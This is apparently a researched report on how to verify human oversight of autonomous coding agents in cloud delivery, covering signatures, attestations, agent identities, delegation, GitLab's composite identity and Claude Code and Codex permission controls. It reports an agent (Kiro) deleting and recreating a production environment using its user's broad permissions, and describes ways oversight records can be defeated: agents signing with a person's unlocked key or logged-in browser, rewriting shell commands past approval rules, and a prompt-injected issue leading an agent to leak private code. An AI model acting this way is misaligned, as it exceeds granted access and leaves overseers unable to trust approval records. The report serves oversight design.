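# Verifiable human oversight of autonomous coding agents in cloud-native software delivery

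## Coding agents, cloud delivery and the meaning of verifiable oversight

An autonomous coding agent is a language model inside a harness, a program that gives the model tools such as a shell, an editor or a cloud provider's interface. The harness runs the commands the model produces, returns the results and records the session. Earlier coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. An agent takes a task description, changes several files, runs the tests and submits the result, and one developer can run several agents at once, as Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

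Many of these agents work in cloud-native software delivery. Teams keep their code under version control, automated pipelines test and package each change, and a cluster of machines, usually managed by Kubernetes, runs the result according to configuration files. A change can therefore go from an agent's session to customers without human involvement. Human oversight means that a person controls which changes reach customers. The oversight is verifiable if an outsider with no particular reason to trust the company can check from the records that a person had this control.

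Estimates of how much code AI writes vary with what people count. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25%. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and it acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its metrics.

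Both companies sell coding tools and report their own figures. By October, in the interview behind Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai was arguing that the percentage no longer measures much because AI now influences nearly every line Google ships. The percentage also never measured agents alone, since AI-generated code includes autocomplete suggestions that engineers accept.

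A pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, is a proposed change to a shared code base that the hosting platform holds for checks and review before anyone merges it. In GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, or 110 million that month, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a smaller share in data from over 700 software companies, where agents made 10.8% of merge requests as of March, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. GitHub's figure covers its whole site, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The nearest estimate in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) comes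 from a Sonar survey, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

Google also claims that engineers approve the code, but Pichai does not explain what approval involves or how anyone outside Google could confirm it.

### From ticket to production

The following example is hypothetical. An online shop's orders service, the program that accepts purchases, slows to a crawl whenever there is a sale. An engineer writes a ticket about it and gives the job to a coding agent with a one-line prompt: keep the orders service from falling over under load. The agent writes a rate limiter, which is code that turns away requests above a certain rate. The limit adapts to the length of the queue of unprocessed orders. With q orders waiting, the service accepts

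L(q) = 400 × max(0.1, 1 − q/2000)

requests per second. That makes 400 when the queue is empty, 300 when 500 orders are waiting, and never fewer than 40. The prompt mentioned neither a limiter nor the queue. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording what agents do, work through a similar case with a more conventional limiter.

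The harness opens a session by sending the model the prompt, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, for instance to read the file that handles incoming orders. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the limiter is written and its tests pass. The session log records all of this in order. The agent then makes a commit, which is a stored snapshot of the code with an author, a message and a pointer to the previous snapshot. It pushes the commit to the shared repository and opens a pull request.

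The push starts the pipeline. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* describes automated jobs that check the formatting, run the code's own tests, and test whether it still works with the programs and services around it. Other jobs scan for security holes. According to Kumari, GitHub's automation service ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026. The repository can block a merge until a reviewer has approved the change or a required check has passed. After the merge, a build service packs the orders service into a container image, which holds the program and everything it needs to run, and stores the image in a registry. A configuration file names the image that should be running. The cluster fetches it and replaces the old copies of the service with new ones, often a few at a time. In many teams, no one has to approve this last step. GitHub's *What 986 million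 code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes code that deploys if it passes, with manual deployments increasingly rare.

A person can step in at almost any point, though with quite different powers.

| Point in the chain | What exists by then | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket and prompt | A description of the task | Narrow the task, or put parts of the system off limits |
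| Agent session | A growing session log | Allow or refuse a tool call, correct the course, stop the run |
| Pull request | One exact change, with test results | Read it, demand changes, approve it or close it |
| Build and image | A packaged program | Set the pipeline's rules in advance, or hold back a release |
| Deployment | A new version ready to start | Approve the rollout, or confine it to a few copies |
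| Production | Live traffic and measurements | Roll back, or switch the limiter off |

The order of the rows can mislead. If the agent's shell holds credentials for the live cluster, the agent can change production during its session, before there is a pull request to review.

Teams designed most of these controls for human authors. Kainan and Hershman point out that a commit carries an author's name and that a reviewer used to be able to later ask that author why they made the change. Once an agent's session ends, the reviewer has nobody to ask. The commit shows what changed in the orders service, but not which model and tools produced the change or what instructions the model received. That information is lost unless somebody kept the session log and linked it to the commit.

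Patent lawyers and regulators both want such records, for different reasons. A US patent depends on conception, which means a human inventor must have formed the complete idea in their mind. In the example, the idea of tying the limit to the queue first appears in the agent's session. If the shop wanted to patent it, its lawyers would go through the prompts and replies to find out what the engineer had contributed. A regulator or auditor wants to know whether a competent person controlled the change, which the law sometimes requires, and has little interest in whose idea it was. They would therefore start with the approval and what happened in production afterwards.

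### Digests, signatures, attestations and policy as code

Four techniques make records like these hard to fake and easy for software to check.

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes the limiter's floor from 0.1 to 0.01, the new digest looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. Git, the standard version-control system, identifies each commit by a digest that covers the files, the message and the previous commit. An approval that names the commit therefore identifies the exact version of the whole code base, including the limiter.

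Anyone can compute a digest, so it doesn't show who vouched for the data. A digital signature provides evidence of that because the signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the shop's build service signs the digest of the new image, the cluster can confirm that the image was signed with the build service's key and hasn't been altered since. This shows that the image came from the build service only if no one else could use the key. A thief or an agent with access to the key could produce equally valid signatures.

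An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an identified artifact. The widely used in-toto format has a subject (the artifact, with its digest), a predicate type (the kind of statement) and a predicate (the content). For the limiter, the subject might be the image, the predicate type "build provenance", and the predicate a record that the build service made this image from this commit at 11:05. A separate attestation could take the commit as its subject and name the person who reviewed it. Kainan and Hershman write that a valid signature shows that a configured signer produced the statement, but not that its claims are true or that the signer left nothing out.

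Policy as code means writing rules in a form that software can evaluate automatically against structured data. Open Policy Agent, an engine for such rules, receives data from another program and returns a decision, which that program enforces. The shop could have a rule that no image of the orders service may start unless an attestation links it to a commit on the main branch, and unless someone on the orders team other than the commit's author has approved that commit. The engine can check this rule by comparing fields, but it cannot check in the same way whether the limiter does what the ticket asked for in prose. Kainan and Hershman accept the same restriction for their own design and suggest passing such questions to a model that reads the session logs. The model's judgement has its own error rate, and they report no results from running the system.

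### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that have little in common. In the strictest, a person must approve each step before the agent takes it. The shop's engineer would confirm each shell command and read each line of the limiter before the merge. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, says people often use the phrase this way, and objects that agents write code faster than people can inspect it. The Harvard data lend this some support, since UA.News reports that the average time from opening a merge request to merging it rose by 49% after companies introduced agents.

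Supervision is looser, in that the agent goes ahead while a person sets the boundaries, watches and can stop it. Morris calls a version of this being "on the loop". An engineer who dislikes the agent's limiter changes the specifications, checks and guidance that produced it instead of repairing it by hand. Morris calls all of these together the "harness", a broader meaning than the program around the model. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* compares the engineer to a manager who steps in only for exceptions, as with a dashboard that raises an alert only when an agent's success rate drops below 98%.

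Review after the fact takes place when the change is already live. The same Thoughtworks essay recommends it as a supplement, with a developer picking three complex pull requests at random each week and reading them closely. In its example, the developer finds an inefficient data structure that every automated test had missed, then adjusts the guidance for later work. This can improve future changes, but it comes too late to prevent the harm a bad limiter does during Saturday's sale.

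Morris works for Thoughtworks, so these two essays represent one consultancy's view, and both argue from experience and analogy. Their worry about approval is still serious. Thoughtworks warns that if agents produce more code than reviewers can keep up with, the choice is between slowing the agents down and "rubber-stamping" code that nobody really understands. Supervision also has a problem that neither essay addresses. Each approval leaves a record, but a supervisor who watches attentively and sees no reason to step in leaves the same trace as one who isn't watching.

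Teams can combine these arrangements within a single change. In the autonomous case that Kainan and Hershman describe, an agent takes a ticket and writes the code on a remote machine with nobody watching, but the resulting commit still awaits review before it is merged. An outsider told only that "there was a human in the loop" cannot know which of these arrangements the team used.

### Five claims inside "verifiable oversight"

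Suppose the shop keeps this approval record for the limiter, again hypothetical:

```
commit:    9f2c61…e1
approver:  t.brandt
decision:  approved
time:      2026-10-14 10:42:07 UTC
```

Somebody who offers this as proof of human oversight is making five separate claims:

1. The approver was a person.
2. That person was authorised to approve the change.
3. The approval covered this exact change.
4. The approval came before the change took effect.
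5. The person understood the change.

Software can show that a person quite likely approved a change, but it infers the person from a device or an account. The approval record contains a login, which the platform verified by checking a credential. An agent on T. Brandt's laptop may be able to use Brandt's credentials, in which case the record names Brandt for an approval that no human gave. Separate accounts for agents help, and so does a security key that someone has to touch. The word "approved" in a record does not show that a person was involved. In one case in Kainan and Hershman, a review agent passes negligible changes with no person involved, and its record carries the result "APPROVED" with the reviewer field absent.

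Authorisation is easier, because the company decides who has it. Software looks up whether Brandt was on the orders team's list of approvers at 10:42 that day, so the company has to keep old versions of the list. The software can also enforce separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. This check would be useful, because in Kainan and Hershman's own example of a commit with a human in the loop, the accountable owner and the sole reviewer are the same login. The lookup cannot show whether the list itself was sensible.

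Software does best at verifying the exact change, because comparing two digests requires no interpretation. But Brandt approved a commit and the cluster runs an image, so an outsider needs the build attestation to connect them. Routine Git housekeeping also rewrites commits and gives them new identifiers, which is why Kainan and Hershman want the evidence to name the commit that arrives on the main branch. If the 2,000 in the limiter's formula is stored in a separate configuration file, someone can also change how the limiter behaves without changing either digest.

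Timestamps are only as reliable a guide to the order of events as the clocks and the people who administer them. A gate, a point that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition, gives stronger evidence. If the cluster refuses every unapproved image and nobody can bypass the gate, any running image must have been approved before it ran. The order also depends on what "took effect" means. If the agent had tested its limiter on the live cluster during the session, the change would have affected customers before Brandt saw it, but the record above would still look in order.

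An approval record can't show whether the reviewer understood the change. Suppose the shop's mobile app retries every refused request immediately. The limiter could then make a sale worse, because the retries would add to the flood of requests just as the service is struggling. The tests pass because the test client never retries. One reviewer works this out, checks that the app now waits between attempts, and approves. Another glances at the passing tests and approves. If both do so from the same account at the same second, their records are identical, so no program that takes the record as its input can tell the two reviewers apart, however good the cryptography is.

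A company can collect more data. It can record how long the pull request was open on the reviewer's screen, keep the review comments, or require a written explanation of the change before the approve button works. Each of these gives some evidence that the reviewer understood the change, but each is easy to fake. A page can stay open while the reviewer is away, and a language model can write the explanation. Comments are probably the best evidence. If a reviewer asked what happens when the app retries, that is decent evidence of having thought about it, though a reviewer who wrote nothing may also have understood the limiter and had nothing to add.

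## Separate identities and limited permissions for agents

An approval record names an account, which identifies a person only if nobody and nothing else uses that account. Suppose that Anna Lind, the engineer who wrote the ticket about the orders service, runs the agent on her own laptop. Unless she sets up something else, the agent works with whatever credentials it finds there: the key that lets her push code, her token for the hosting platform, her login for the cloud provider. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, a proposed design for agent credentials, calls these bearer secrets, because whoever holds one can use it from any machine. The shop's log for that morning might then read:

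```
10:31:12  a.lind  pushed branch      orders/rate-limiter
10:33:40  a.lind  restarted service  orders-staging
10:35:02  a.lind  changed setting    queue_max 2000 -> 4000
```

The agent pushed the branch and changed the setting, while Lind restarted the service by hand. The request log doesn't show who did what, because all three requests used Lind's credentials. The agent's session log should contain the push and the new setting but not the restart, which suggests that Lind did the restart. But the session log is a file on her laptop that she can edit, and a command missing from it could still have come from the agent, since agents start other programs whose actions the harness may not record. If the new setting breaks the next sale, Lind can blame the agent, and the request log can't disprove it. If an auditor asks who controlled the setting, the company can name Lind, because the change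 was made with her credentials.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one credential for another, calls this impersonation. Within a given context, a program that impersonates a user has that user's rights and is "indistinguishable" from the user.

Agents often share an identity with a person or with other programs. In a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 31% said that agents in their organisation act under a human user's identity, and 43% said that agents use shared service accounts, which are machine accounts used by several programs. Respondents could give more than one answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), gives the survey's best-known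 figure, 68%. This figure is weaker than it looks because it includes everyone who could not tell agents from humans "very clearly", and 69% of the same respondents agreed that they can trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

### The Kiro outage at AWS

An agent that uses someone else's account also gets that account's permissions. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that this had contributed to an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the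 environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval. The newspaper also reported another outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer.

Amazon published a reply the next day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and saying that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The outage hit one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson also confirmed the December outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, reporting for Reuters, and called it brief.

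Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which fits the newspaper's report that the agent had its user's rights. Amazon is also right that a person in the same role could have deleted the environment. But an engineer who gives an agent a broad role accepts in advance every action the role permits, without choosing each one. A separate, narrower role for Kiro would have prevented the deletion, whoever was at fault. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense on either account.

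Outsiders can't settle the remaining questions because Amazon's post-mortem is internal. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents for a March meeting about a series of later incidents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and CNBC found that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

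### A machine identity for each agent

The obvious fix is to give the agent its own account. The first and third lines of the shop's log would then show an account name such as `orders-coder`, and only the restart would show Lind's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes, gives a separate account to every agent and to every class of server that provides tools to agents. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its own developers, warns that if agents share an account, the same user might appear to have both created and reviewed a merge request.

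Ordinary service accounts also have weaknesses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a developer usually creates a long-lived credential, embeds it in a configuration file and grants it standing permissions that nobody reviews. This is riskier with an agent, which chooses its actions while running, from inputs the developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. Stored secrets are still the norm. Ganesan cites a count of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, the family of standards for limited access that Jones and colleagues extend.

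Workload identity does away with the stored secret. The platform that runs a program issues its credential, on the basis of what the platform can observe about the program. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is the software that implements it. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) sets out how SPIRE works, and for the shop's agent the steps would be these:

1. A central server, which signs all credentials, checks the machine on which the agent will run. The machine proves its identity with, for instance, a document from the cloud provider or a security chip.
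2. The agent's harness asks a SPIRE helper program on that machine for a credential. It presents no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system or Kubernetes which program is calling and how the platform scheduled it.
4. If the answer fits an identity that the shop has registered, the harness receives a signed credential with a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/agents/orders-coder`.

The credential is valid for minutes, and SPIRE replaces it automatically while the program runs. A copy stolen from a log file will probably have expired.

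OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, serves the same purpose between companies. If the agent runs in a hosted pipeline, the pipeline platform can sign a token that states the repository, the branch and the job. The cloud provider checks the signature and returns a temporary credential for a role the shop has reserved for that job. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends this kind of exchange over static cloud keys, partly because the provider's audit trail then shows which workload acted. It also recommends tokens that only one named service accepts. If the shop starts a new job for each ticket, every credential belongs to one task, and the shop can separate the log entries for the limiter from those for other work.

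None of this determines what the agent may do. SPIFFE handles only authentication, as *Federating Trust Perimeters* points out, so authorisation needs a policy engine or separate credentials that carry permissions. The shop would still have to write a rule letting `orders-coder` push branches to the orders repository but not merge them or touch the live cluster. AWS would have needed a similar rule, since giving an agent its own name doesn't limit what it can delete if it has an administrator's role.

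Specialists disagree about how well workload identity suits agents. The people behind AIMS, a draft framework at the Internet Engineering Task Force, argue in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that an agent is a workload like any other, and that the industry needs an agreed way to combine its existing standards more than it needs new ones. *AIP* (2026) objects that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, and that an identity issued for a tool call has no counterpart in the protocol that agents use with one another. It also found "TODO Security" where the AIMS draft should have covered authorisation. *AIP* proposes a competing protocol, so it has reason to look for gaps, though it concedes that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for stable programs inside a cluster. For coding agents, the more awkward limitation, which Ganesan mentions, is that workload identity fits developers'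 laptops poorly and has no place for a human approver.

### Delegation that names the agent and the person

With a machine identity alone, the log shows that `orders-coder` pushed a branch but not that Lind asked for it. Jones and colleagues call the alternative to impersonation delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while acting as the person's representative. Lind's harness sends a token service two credentials, one for Lind as the subject and one for the agent as the actor. The service checks both and can return a single token that names both. In simplified form:

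```
subject:   a.lind
actor:     agents/orders-coder
audience:  git.shop.example
scope:     push branches to orders
expires:   2026-10-14 10:45 UTC
```

The hosting platform can now log the push under both names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes adding the task, the permitted tools, the network destinations, a budget and an expiry, so that the agent has permission for only one job.

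Delegation also protects against the confused deputy problem. If `orders-coder` can read the payroll repository and Lind can't, she could ask the agent to fetch payroll files. A service that checks both names can refuse the request. Similarly, in Kubernetes the agent can send Lind's name along with its own credential. The cluster then applies her permissions and records both identities in its audit log. Kubernetes calls this impersonation, although in the terms of Jones and colleagues it is closer to delegation.

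The standard does not require the token service to issue a token with two names. Existing specifications also define no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, according to McGuinness (2026), whose draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* tries to fill that gap. An outsider who wants to follow the limiter from the repository to the cluster may therefore have to learn a different convention at each step. The names are also attached to a token or a session, which *aiAuthZ* (2026) argues leaves individual tool calls unauthenticated. It proposes checking every call against the person who most recently authorised the session.

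### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab sells a version of delegation as part of its development platform. GitLab (2025) introduced it in *Improve AI security in GitLab with composite identities* because questions such as "who authored this code?" had become hard to answer. When Lind starts an agent on the platform, GitLab creates a token that belongs to the agent's service account and carries Lind's user ID. For every request, GitLab checks the permissions of both the service account and Lind, and refuses the request if either lacks access.

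According to GitLab's user documentation, *Composite identity*, the agent gets the narrower of Lind's role and the service account's, so if Lind is a Maintainer and the service account is a Developer, the agent has a Developer's rights. This prevents the agent from gaining powers through Lind, or Lind through the agent, but it doesn't confine the agent to the task. The agent can reach any project that Lind can access and the service account belongs to, even if she has never used the agent there. An administrator can access every project, so when an administrator uses the agent, only the service account's memberships limit which projects it can reach.

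GitLab's records of the limiter would name different authors in different places:

| Record | Who appears in it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Merge request | Lind, as author | Keeps her from approving it herself |
| Commit, "author" field | The service account | The agent generated the change |
| Commit, "committer" field | Lind | An optional setting bars committers from approving |
| Audit event | The service account "on behalf of" Lind | Records both identities |

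The first row is the least intuitive. By default, GitLab stops people from approving their own merge requests. If the agent were the author, Lind could have it write the limiter and then approve the result alone. GitLab therefore treats prompting an AI system as equivalent to writing the code for compliance purposes. That makes sense for an auditor concerned with separation of duties. But the author field would mislead a patent lawyer who took it as evidence of who thought of the queue-based limit, because GitLab enters Lind's name whether she designed the limiter or typed one vague sentence.

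The conventions have also changed. An earlier version of GitLab's documentation called the service account the primary author and the human the secondary author, but the current version reverses these roles. The audit events have followed the scheme in the table only since GitLab 19.3. Anyone reading old records needs to know which rules applied at the time.

GitLab's composite identity does not apply to the interactive agent chat in the web interface and the code editor. Scheduled automations run under a service account alone, with no human name attached. Evidence of what an agent read is also incomplete. One set of audit events covers requests through GitLab's REST interface but not Git operations such as copying a whole repository. Another exists only if an administrator turned on storage beforehand, and GitLab deletes session records after a retention period.

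### What a signed commit proves

The log entries discussed so far are kept by a platform, so an outsider has to trust whoever runs it. A signature on the commit, however, can be passed along with the code.

An unsigned commit does not prove who wrote it, because Git copies the author's name and e-mail address from a settings file, where anyone can enter any name. The agent could record the limiter as Brandt's work with a single command. A signature covers the whole commit, including the name. If the signature is valid for Lind's key, a person or program with access to that key signed exactly this commit.

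That is a narrower claim than "Lind wrote this" or "Lind read this". Many developers set Git to sign every commit automatically and keep the key unlocked while they work. An agent in Lind's terminal then signs its commits with her key, and the hosting platform shows its usual "verified" badge. The signature doesn't prove the time of the commit either, because that comes from the laptop's clock. Platforms also sign commits themselves. GitLab's developer guide says that when GitLab signs a commit made through its interface, it may put its own identity in the committer field. Such a signature shows where someone made the commit but doesn't identify the person.

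Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Its commit-signing tool creates a new key pair for Lind and sends her to a login page, such as Google's or GitHub's. The login provider returns an OpenID Connect token with her e-mail address. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that address for ten minutes. The tool signs the commit, discards the private key, and records the signature in a public transparency log as evidence that the commit was signed while the certificate was valid. No key remains on the laptop for a thief or an agent to use later. An agent in a pipeline can follow the same steps with the pipeline's token, and the certificate then names the pipeline job instead of a person.

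This means trusting the login instead. If Lind's browser is still logged in and the agent can control it, the agent may also be able to complete the login page and get a certificate that names her.

Some coding agents add a "co-authored-by" line with the name of the model to the end of the commit message. This line does not prove who wrote the code, because it is ordinary text that Lind can delete before she commits or add to code that she wrote alone. Signing the commit protects the line from later changes but does not make it true. The line is still useful to colleagues who want to know how a change came about and to researchers who count agents' commits, provided they remember that a missing line does not show that no agent was involved.

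### Mandates in the Agent Authenticator proposal

A signature made with an agent's own key shows which agent acted, but not what a person had allowed it to do. In November 2026, Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed a design that would put both into one credential.

The design builds on passkeys, the key pairs that phones and laptops keep in secure hardware and use only after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. An agent can't operate a passkey, so Ganesan adds a separate program, the authenticator, that holds keys for the agent in similar hardware and never exposes them to the model. The harness supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a malicious instruction in a web page can't make the agent sign in to an impostor.

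Before the agent can use a credential, a person signs a mandate with their own passkey. Lind's might contain:

```
agent key:       3b91…0c
services:        git.shop.example, deploy.shop.example
allowed:         push branch, open pull request, roll out
needs approval:  roll out
delegation:      none
expires:         2026-10-14 18:00 UTC
```

A real mandate would also name the authenticator and the minimum protection for its keys. If Lind let the agent hand work to other agents, each of them would need a mandate no broader than the first.

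Each time the agent contacts a service, the authenticator compares the action with the mandate and signs a statement if the action is allowed. In that statement, the flag `mb` means that the action is within the mandate, and `ha` means that a human approved this specific action. Pushing the limiter's branch would set only `mb`. For the rollout, the authenticator would send a summary to Lind's phone, and her passkey would sign a digest of that one request, so nobody could reuse the approval for a different rollout. The service checks her signature itself, so it doesn't have to trust the `ha` flag.

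The two flags make a distinction that "approved" alone does not. A change passed only by Kainan and Hershman's review agent could carry `mb` but never `ha`, so an auditor could search for every production change that had only `mb`. But the design doesn't appear to require different people to set the agent to work and approve the rollout, so the shop would still need its own rule on separation of duties.

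The Agent Authenticator is a design that Ganesan has not fully built, and he reports no measurements. He judges that it would have blocked or contained each of five real incidents, but he is assessing his own design against incidents he selected. In one incident from 2025, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to copy private code into a public pull request. The agent could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. A mandate limited to named repositories would plausibly have contained the incident. Ganesan also concedes that most desktop systems cannot reliably show which program asked for a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat the check he relies on.

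### Accounts and people

Even a complete set of these controls identifies only accounts. Suppose Lind goes home and leaves an agent running in a browser where she is logged in to GitLab. At two in the morning, the agent starts a second one to fix a failing test. GitLab creates a composite token, checks Lind's permissions, and records the second agent's work as "on behalf of" Lind. Each entry is correct by GitLab's rules, even though Lind was asleep at the time.

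If starting an agent had required a touch on a hardware security key, the first agent could not have started the second without someone in the room. A fingerprint is stronger evidence than a PIN because it links the touch to a person who enrolled a finger on that device, whereas a colleague who knows the PIN can stand in for Lind. This is about as close as a credential comes to showing that a person was at the keyboard, though only at the moment of the touch. If Lind authenticated at nine in an ordinary session and the account acted at 10:42, the log entry doesn't show who was there at 10:42.

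## Approval before an agent acts

Lind's login at nine doesn't show whether she knew what her agent was doing at 10:42. A permission prompt can partly establish this, because the harness stops just before an action and waits for someone to answer.

Suppose the orders agent has finished the limiter and wants to push its branch. The model replies with a tool call for the shell command `git push origin orders/rate-limiter`. Before running it, the harness compares the call with a list of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Lind's rules might look like this:

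```
deny    Bash(kubectl delete *)
ask     Bash(git push *)
allow   Bash(npm test)
```

"Bash" is the shell, and the asterisk stands for any text. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code prompt the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, so no allow rule can override a deny rule. The push matches the ask rule, so the harness runs it only after Lind sees the command on her screen and accepts it.

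A company can also add a hook, a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool call. Anthropic says that in its toolkit for building agents, a call goes through hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode and allow rules. If the call is still undecided, it goes to a callback, a function in the surrounding application that can ask a person for approval. The shop could write a hook that checks the sales calendar and refuses every production change on a sale day, which a text pattern can't do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar hooks. OpenAI says someone has to review and trust a hook before Codex will run it, unless an administrator manages the hook.

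Approval rules match a command as written, but a shell usually offers several ways to write the same thing. Claude Code has a built-in check for deletions of important directories, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox. In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however it is written.

### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

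When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. Claude Code had six modes in November 2026:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| acceptEdits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working directory | Claude Code asks the user |
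| Plan | Research, but no edits to the source code | The user approves a plan, which ends the mode |
| Auto | Reads, edits in the working directory, and whatever a classifier passes | The classifier blocks them |
| dontAsk | What Manual runs, plus anything an allow rule covers | Claude Code refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home directory, still prompt |

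Deny rules apply in every mode. Anthropic recommends bypassPermissions mode only for isolated environments such as containers without internet access, and administrators can turn it off.

Codex separates two settings that Claude Code's modes partly combine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can reach, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access and asks before going beyond these limits. A stricter policy called `untrusted` ran only known-safe read operations automatically. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since retired this policy, along with an older flag that ran the agent in the project folder without prompts.

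An auditor who finds no approval prompts in a session log therefore can't conclude much without knowing the product and its settings. Lind would have confirmed most edits to the limiter in Manual mode but none in Codex's default setup, because all of them were inside the project folder.

Users can also change the setting during a session. Claude Code users switch modes with a keystroke, and some command prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a single answer can approve one command and end routine prompts for the rest of the session. Plan mode has a similar option. Lind might approve a plan that says "add a rate limiter to the orders service" and leave the individual commands to the classifier. The log would then contain her approval of a plan written before the code existed.

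### When a classifier decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August. By November, recent versions started in auto mode by default on every plan. Organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

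The classifier receives the user's messages, the standing project instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for read-only lookups. When Claude Code sends the classifier request itself, it removes the tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the verdict directly. The default rules block production deployments, changes to production feature flags, disabling the pipeline's checks, merging a pull request that no human has approved, and approving the agent's own pull request. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, if a user is available.

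The defaults allow the agent to push to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main branch. The orders agent could therefore push the limiter to the main branch without a pull request or a human decision, unless the hosting platform protects that branch or the shop adds an ask rule for pushes.

A user can clear some blocks by writing a chat message that names the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, but a message that also names the branch may be. This is convenient for Lind, but her approval is awkward to use as evidence because it is a sentence in a conversation, and whether it covered the action depended on how a model read it.

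Codex has an optional equivalent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that receives a condensed transcript and the exact request, and decides whether the main agent may cross the sandbox boundary. The transcript typically includes relevant tool outputs, which Claude Code's own classifier requests leave out. Under the default policy, the reviewer allows low-risk and medium-risk actions, requires sufficient user authorisation for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still refuse it. OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because the main one is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

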